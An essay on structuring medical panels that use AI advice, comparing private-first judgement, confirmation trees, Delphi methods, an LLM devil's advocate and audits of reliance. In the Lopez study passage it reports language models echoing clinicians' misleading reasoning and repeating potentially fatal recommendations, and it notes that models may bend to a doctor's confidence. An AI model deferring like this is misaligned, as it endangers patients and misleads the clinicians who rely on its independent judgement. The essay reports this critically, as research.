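A rule that two people must check a match adds little protection against error if both of them start from the software's answer. An organisation can easily have panel members judge a case before they see the tool's advice, show the advice to only one member, or reserve discussion for disputed cases. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements, but usually one at a time, and often with people working alone.

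### One case, step by step

Suppose a scan shows a 14 mm spot in the lung of a 68-year-old patient. A radiologist, a chest physician and a surgeon must choose between a biopsy now and another scan in six weeks. A program estimates the chance of cancer at 85%, based only on the scan.

Each doctor starts by studying the file alone and writing down a probability, a recommendation and the main reasons. The radiologist writes 60% and the surgeon 70%. Both cite the spot's irregular edge and recommend a biopsy. The physician writes 30% and recommends waiting, because the patient had pneumonia a month ago and inflammation can look like a tumour. This step guards against automation bias and deference to a senior colleague, because the doctors haven't yet seen the software's answer or each other's.

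The hospital then releases the program's estimate, in case the program detected something all three doctors missed. It shows all four estimates side by side with their reasons, hiding the doctors' names but labelling the program's estimate. This arrangement is meant to bring out facts that only one member knows. The radiologist and the surgeon now learn about the pneumonia, which nobody had mentioned on the request form.

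The doctors focus on the point in dispute, whether the pneumonia explains the spot. The radiologist looks at the images again and finds traces of infection in the lung around the spot. The program's estimate could not have accounted for the pneumonia. If the doctors had discussed only whether to trust the program, they might have used it to break the tie, as some of the online groups did with COMPAS.

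The doctors then vote again in private, so nobody has to give in to the others in public. Two choose another scan and the surgeon still prefers a biopsy. The hospital records the first estimates, the program's estimate, the reason for overruling it and the surgeon's dissent. If the spot has grown in six weeks, the panel can find out who was right and why.

| Step | Failure it targets | Testing so far |
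|---|---|---|
| Private judgement with reasons | Copying the tool or a colleague | With professionals, mostly working alone |
| Release of the tool's advice | Missing what the tool detected | With professionals, mostly working alone |
| Sharing of all opinions | Facts and doubts that one member keeps back | With professionals, but only numbers and without a tool |
| Discussion of disagreements | Letting the tool settle disputes | With professionals, in breast screening |
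| Final private vote | Conformity | With lay people, but not against an open vote |
| Written record | Mistakes that nobody notices or learns from | Merely proposed |

There seems to be no trial of the whole sequence with professionals.

### Advice before or after private judgement

People who have already reached an answer might examine the tool's advice more critically. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with members of the public, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer beside half of the pairs and had to request it for the rest. They requested it 27% of the time, usually followed it, and were about equally accurate under both arrangements. In a second experiment, people could ask for a score showing how similar the AI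 rated the faces. Those who asked became less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right.

In a third experiment, 86 people judged each pair alone and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They were right on 93.2% of pairs, not significantly more often than when they saw the AI's answer from the start. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, they kept their correct answer 84% of the time, but when it rightly contradicted them, they kept their mistake 41% of the time. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people had already made the same mistake, so nothing prompted them to look again. They shared the AI's error on 2.8% of all pairs, compared with 2.1% when they saw its answer from the start.

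The evidence from doctors is no clearer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports results by order for the trial of 70 clinicians mentioned earlier. The 27 who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and the 43 who wrote down their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, which is unlikely to be due to chance. They also took about a minute less per case, though this could be due to chance.

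This test of timing was flawed because clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI program along with the case. The AI had been told to analyse the case independently, but its second opinion partly repeated the clinician's. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% of the time when the AI did.

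Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how language models echo a clinician's reasoning, using simulations with 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Compared with working alone, the models listed the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often after reading an expert's reasoning that included it, and 5.4 points less often after reading reasoning that left it out. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. The models also repeated some of the dangerous next steps in the misleading reasoning. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. Telling a model that the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy.

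A panel can avoid the problem by having the program produce its answer before anyone enters an opinion. The panel can still withhold that answer until the members have written down their own.

Professionals who form a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation may not stay independent once they see it. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, tested an AI system on 82 difficult hormone and metabolism cases. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57% of them, while junior specialists working alone did so in 35%. Five of those specialists then reviewed the AI's answers and revised their own. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses and finished with 48% to 56% right. Three other junior specialists, who had the AI's answers from the start, got 45% to 60% right.

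Surprisingly, the doctors who judged first ended up closer to the AI. Their results correlated with the AI's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who had its answers from the start. Perhaps doctors who have run out of ideas on a hard case have little reason to resist a better-informed answer. But the groups were tiny and consisted of different people.

These studies give little reason to expect that a single person will be more accurate if they form their own judgement before seeing the tool's answer, and the puzzle groups described earlier also scored about the same in either order. Panels have a better reason to do this. If three doctors write down their answers before they see the tool's, the panel can find out where they disagree, and later whether the tool helped.

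### A second doctor instead of advice

Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree" that keeps the AI's advice hidden from people. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. This is much like Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, except that the two people do not discuss the case.

To test the tree, the researchers reused ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four were medical, two on skin cancer and two on bowel lesions. The others included faked videos, news headlines and predictions of rearrest. The researchers combined the answers of people who had worked unaided and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

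The tree did better than advice because people who were given advice seldom changed their minds. When the AI was right and contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and contradicted them, they kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree was therefore 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the tree is more accurate overall if the AI is right on more than about 53% of cases, and in these data it was right on 77%.

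A hospital that is mainly worried about staff following a faulty tool might still prefer advice, since the tree does worse when the tool is wrong. The tree also needs a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, yet the study compared it with only one advised person. Its performance depends heavily on who breaks the tie. For the weakest third of participants, the tree beat advice by 17 points if the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but did 1 point worse if the tie-breaker was also weak. A hospital could therefore reserve its best diagnosticians for the disputed cases.

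The researchers assembled the decisions by computer, so nobody in the study worked this way. In a clinic, a second doctor who was called in would know that a colleague and the program had disagreed. The tree also has no step at which the physician in the lung example could mention the pneumonia. It is better suited to cases in which everyone reads the same image than to cases in which each doctor knows something different.

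### Who sees the advice, and in which cases

When all members of a panel read the same advice, their answers become more alike. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), raters diagnosed 100 eye cases before and after reading an AI system's answer. Their agreement on the most likely diagnosis rose from 66% to 77%. Their diagnoses also improved, so some of the added agreement was on correct answers.

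Showing the advice to only one member preserves more independence. In the earlier example of three judges and a shared tool, the majority is right on 85.3% of cases if only one judge sees the advice and 82.9% if all three do. The difference is much greater when the tool is wrong, at 70.3% and 31.6% respectively.

The drawback of showing the software's advice to only one member is that people often fail to mention facts that only they know. That member therefore has to report the advice at a fixed point, after the others have committed to their own judgements. Showing the advice to everyone after they have judged privately is nearly the same, but it seems simpler and doesn't leave one person to decide how to present the advice.

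A panel that discusses only disputed cases saves a great deal of time, but it misses mistakes that everyone made. A reasonable compromise is to discuss every disputed case and a small random sample of the cases on which everyone agreed. The sample won't catch most shared mistakes, but it shows roughly how common they are.

It seems better to label the software's opinion and note what information it used than to hide its source. In the disclosure experiment with breast images, reviewers dismissed correct AI flags about as often whether or not they knew the source. The doctors in the lung example could discount the program's estimate sensibly only because they knew that it rested on the scan alone. It seems better to hide the doctors' names, though, because a doctor's rank could sway the others.

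### Delphi and nominal groups

Organisations separated private judgement from discussion long before they had software to consult. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts. The experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with reasons. They then revise their answers, and after two or more rounds the coordinator takes the median or average. In the lung example, the doctors would see the estimates of 30%, 60% and 70% and read about the pneumonia without learning who had raised it.

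In the nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven devised around 1970, people meet and begin by writing down their ideas in silence. They then take turns presenting one idea at a time until the list is complete. The group discusses the list to clarify it, and each member ranks or rates the options in private. The lung example essentially follows this procedure, with a tool's estimate added.

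The evidence for Delphi is fairly good. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, compared it with pooling people's separate answers. Delphi was more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it outperformed other structured methods.

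Results for nominal groups are more mixed. In a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, groups that estimated, talked and estimated again gave the best probability estimates, and Delphi groups gave the worst. Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong (2011) had 227 people answer ten factual questions and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi, nominal groups, prediction markets and ordinary meetings. Delphi was more accurate than the average of people's separate answers, but nominal groups improved little on that average. However, members had no special facts to share on those questions, so the study left out one of the main reasons to meet.

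None of these studies gave the groups advice from software. If all the experts in a Delphi process have consulted the same program before the first round, the summary will show them a consensus that the program created. To prevent this, the experts would need to answer the first questionnaire without the program, and the coordinator could then add the program's answer to the summary. Delphi takes too long for a patient who needs a decision today, but it could suit doctors at different hospitals reviewing a rare case.

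### A program that objects

Groups can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging decision. People in this role often argue unconvincingly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues. A language model has no standing in the group to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a language model in this role with 350 people recruited online, in 120 groups of two or three.

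The task was again to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Each person made a private prediction and then saw the prediction of a program called RiskComp. The group discussed the case, everyone made a final private prediction, and the majority decided. The researchers had trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the test, it predicted correctly for only 37.5% of that group and 62.5% of the other defendants.

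Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, GPT-3.5 played that role, objecting either to RiskComp's prediction or to the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever someone gave a reason for the view it was meant to oppose.

Of the four versions, only the one that challenged RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and the confidence interval reached almost to zero. With four versions and several outcomes, one result of this size could easily arise by chance. No version significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp when it was wrong, and the gain in accuracy came mainly from the kinds of defendants that RiskComp had been trained on. The version that posted criticisms of RiskComp at the start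 may even have made groups follow RiskComp's correct predictions more often. Challenging the majority had no clear effect.

The groups whose accuracy rose also rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. Constant argument may be unpleasant even when it helps. The model's output was also repetitive and included requests for facts that nobody had, and one participant suggested that the group "Let the devil dance by its own". A newer model would probably produce better arguments, but the experiment gives hospitals little reason to rely on one as a safeguard.

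A tool may help more if it discusses its own recommendation. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for predicting whether applicants would get into graduate school. People stated how much each aspect of an application, such as grades or research, affected their prediction. The system then discussed the aspects on which its estimate differed from theirs, and either side could revise its estimates. On difficult applications, people using the system made better predictions and relied on the AI more appropriately than people who received an ordinary recommendation with an explanation.

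They were not admissions officers, and each worked alone. Lopez's results also suggest that a program that revises its estimate during a discussion may be responding to a doctor's confidence rather than to a good argument, so the panel should keep the program's original answer on record.

### Cockpit crews and emergencies

Airlines have trained crew members for decades to challenge one another. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues, traces this training to accidents in the 1970s. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted the crew. Both aircraft could still have landed safely, so airlines and researchers examined how crews worked together. Crew resource management teaches captains to invite objections, junior pilots to raise them without being asked, and everyone to discuss "what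 is right, not who is right."

In one technique, a pilot states an intended action, a colleague checks it against the plan, and both watch the result. On a hospital panel, a radiologist might say "I'm going to clear this vessel because it continues as a normal loop", and a colleague would have to find the loop before agreeing. This might have helped the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator, because having to confirm a particular statement aloud is a more specific duty than being responsible for monitoring.

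The evidence that such training prevents accidents is weaker than the training's reputation suggests. Eduardo Salas and colleagues (2006) reviewed 28 evaluations in aviation, medicine and other industries. Trainees usually liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether safety improved. Shively and colleagues want to extend the training to automation, but they report no experiment that tests the idea. Under their proposal, pilots could question a program's reasoning, and the program could alert them to problems with their plan.

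A useful idea for emergencies is the "working agreement", which sets out in advance who does what in a given situation. A doctor treating a suspected stroke at night can't wait for a panel, but a panel can meet beforehand to decide how that doctor should use the software. It might agree that the doctor acts at once if the doctor and the software both find a blocked artery. If only the software finds one, the doctor phones a specialist. If nobody answers within five minutes, the doctor takes the course the panel judged would do less harm if it proved wrong. The panel reviews the case the next day.

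Such agreements move deliberation to before and after the decision, so they can't correct a mistake while the patient is being treated. In medicine, they are still only a proposal. When staff have a few minutes but no time for a full meeting, the brief cross-checks tested in French emergency departments are better supported by evidence.

### A simple audit

Once the correct answers are known, a hospital can check its arrangement by sorting cases into the eight patterns of reliance described earlier, using the majority of the panel's private first votes as the first judgement. It can then count how often the panel corrected the tool's errors, adopted them, or rejected correct advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) used similar categories for individual pathologists, who went from a correct diagnosis without AI to a wrong one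 with it in 32 readings (0.6%).

The table shows an invented audit of 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers.

| First vote | Tool's advice | Final decision | Cases | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 695 | no error |
| wrong | right | right | 105 | correct advice accepted |
| right | right | wrong | 5 | correct advice rejected |
| wrong | right | wrong | 45 | correct advice rejected |
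| right | wrong | right | 70 | tool error rescued |
| wrong | wrong | right | 5 | tool error rescued |
| right | wrong | wrong | 30 | tool error adopted |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 45 | tool error adopted |

Out of 1,000 cases, the panel's first votes were right on 800, the tool on 850 and the panel's final decisions on 875. The panel corrected 75 of the tool's 150 errors and adopted the other 75. It also rejected correct advice 50 times, so its final decisions were right on 25 more cases than the tool (75 − 50).

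Even with 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the panel's advantage over the tool runs from about 3 to 47 cases. A department that audits 200 cases and finds that its panel corrected the tool 15 times and wrongly overruled it 10 times can't tell whether the panel is better than the tool.

Suppose each doctor needs four minutes to judge a case alone, and a discussion takes all three doctors ten minutes. Judging all 1,000 cases privately takes 200 hours of staff time, and discussing them all takes another 500. The first vote and the tool disagreed on only 250 cases. Discussing the other 750 took 375 hours, corrected five errors and introduced five new ones. If the panel had discussed only the disputed cases, it would have made as many correct decisions in 325 hours instead of 700. Discussing a random sample of 50 of the agreed cases would take another 25 hours. The sample would include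 about three cases where the vote and the tool were both wrong, though the panel might not recognise these mistakes until later tests revealed them.

Without the panel, the hospital would probably have one doctor use the tool. If that doctor took four minutes per case and got 860 cases right, the work would take 67 hours. The panel would then get 15 more cases right but take 258 more hours, or about 17 hours per additional correct decision. That is a reasonable amount of time to prevent a missed cancer, but too much to prevent an unnecessary repeat scan. The confirmation tree would take about 89 hours if a third of cases needed a second doctor, as in Berger's data, so a hospital should try it before using a full panel.

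The audit also needs repeating whenever the software changes. Suppose an update makes the tool right on 950 of 1,000 cases, and the panel still corrects half of the tool's errors and rejects about 6% of its correct advice. The panel would then correct 25 errors and reject correct advice 56 times, so it would get 31 fewer cases right than the updated tool alone, even though it had got 25 more right than the old one.
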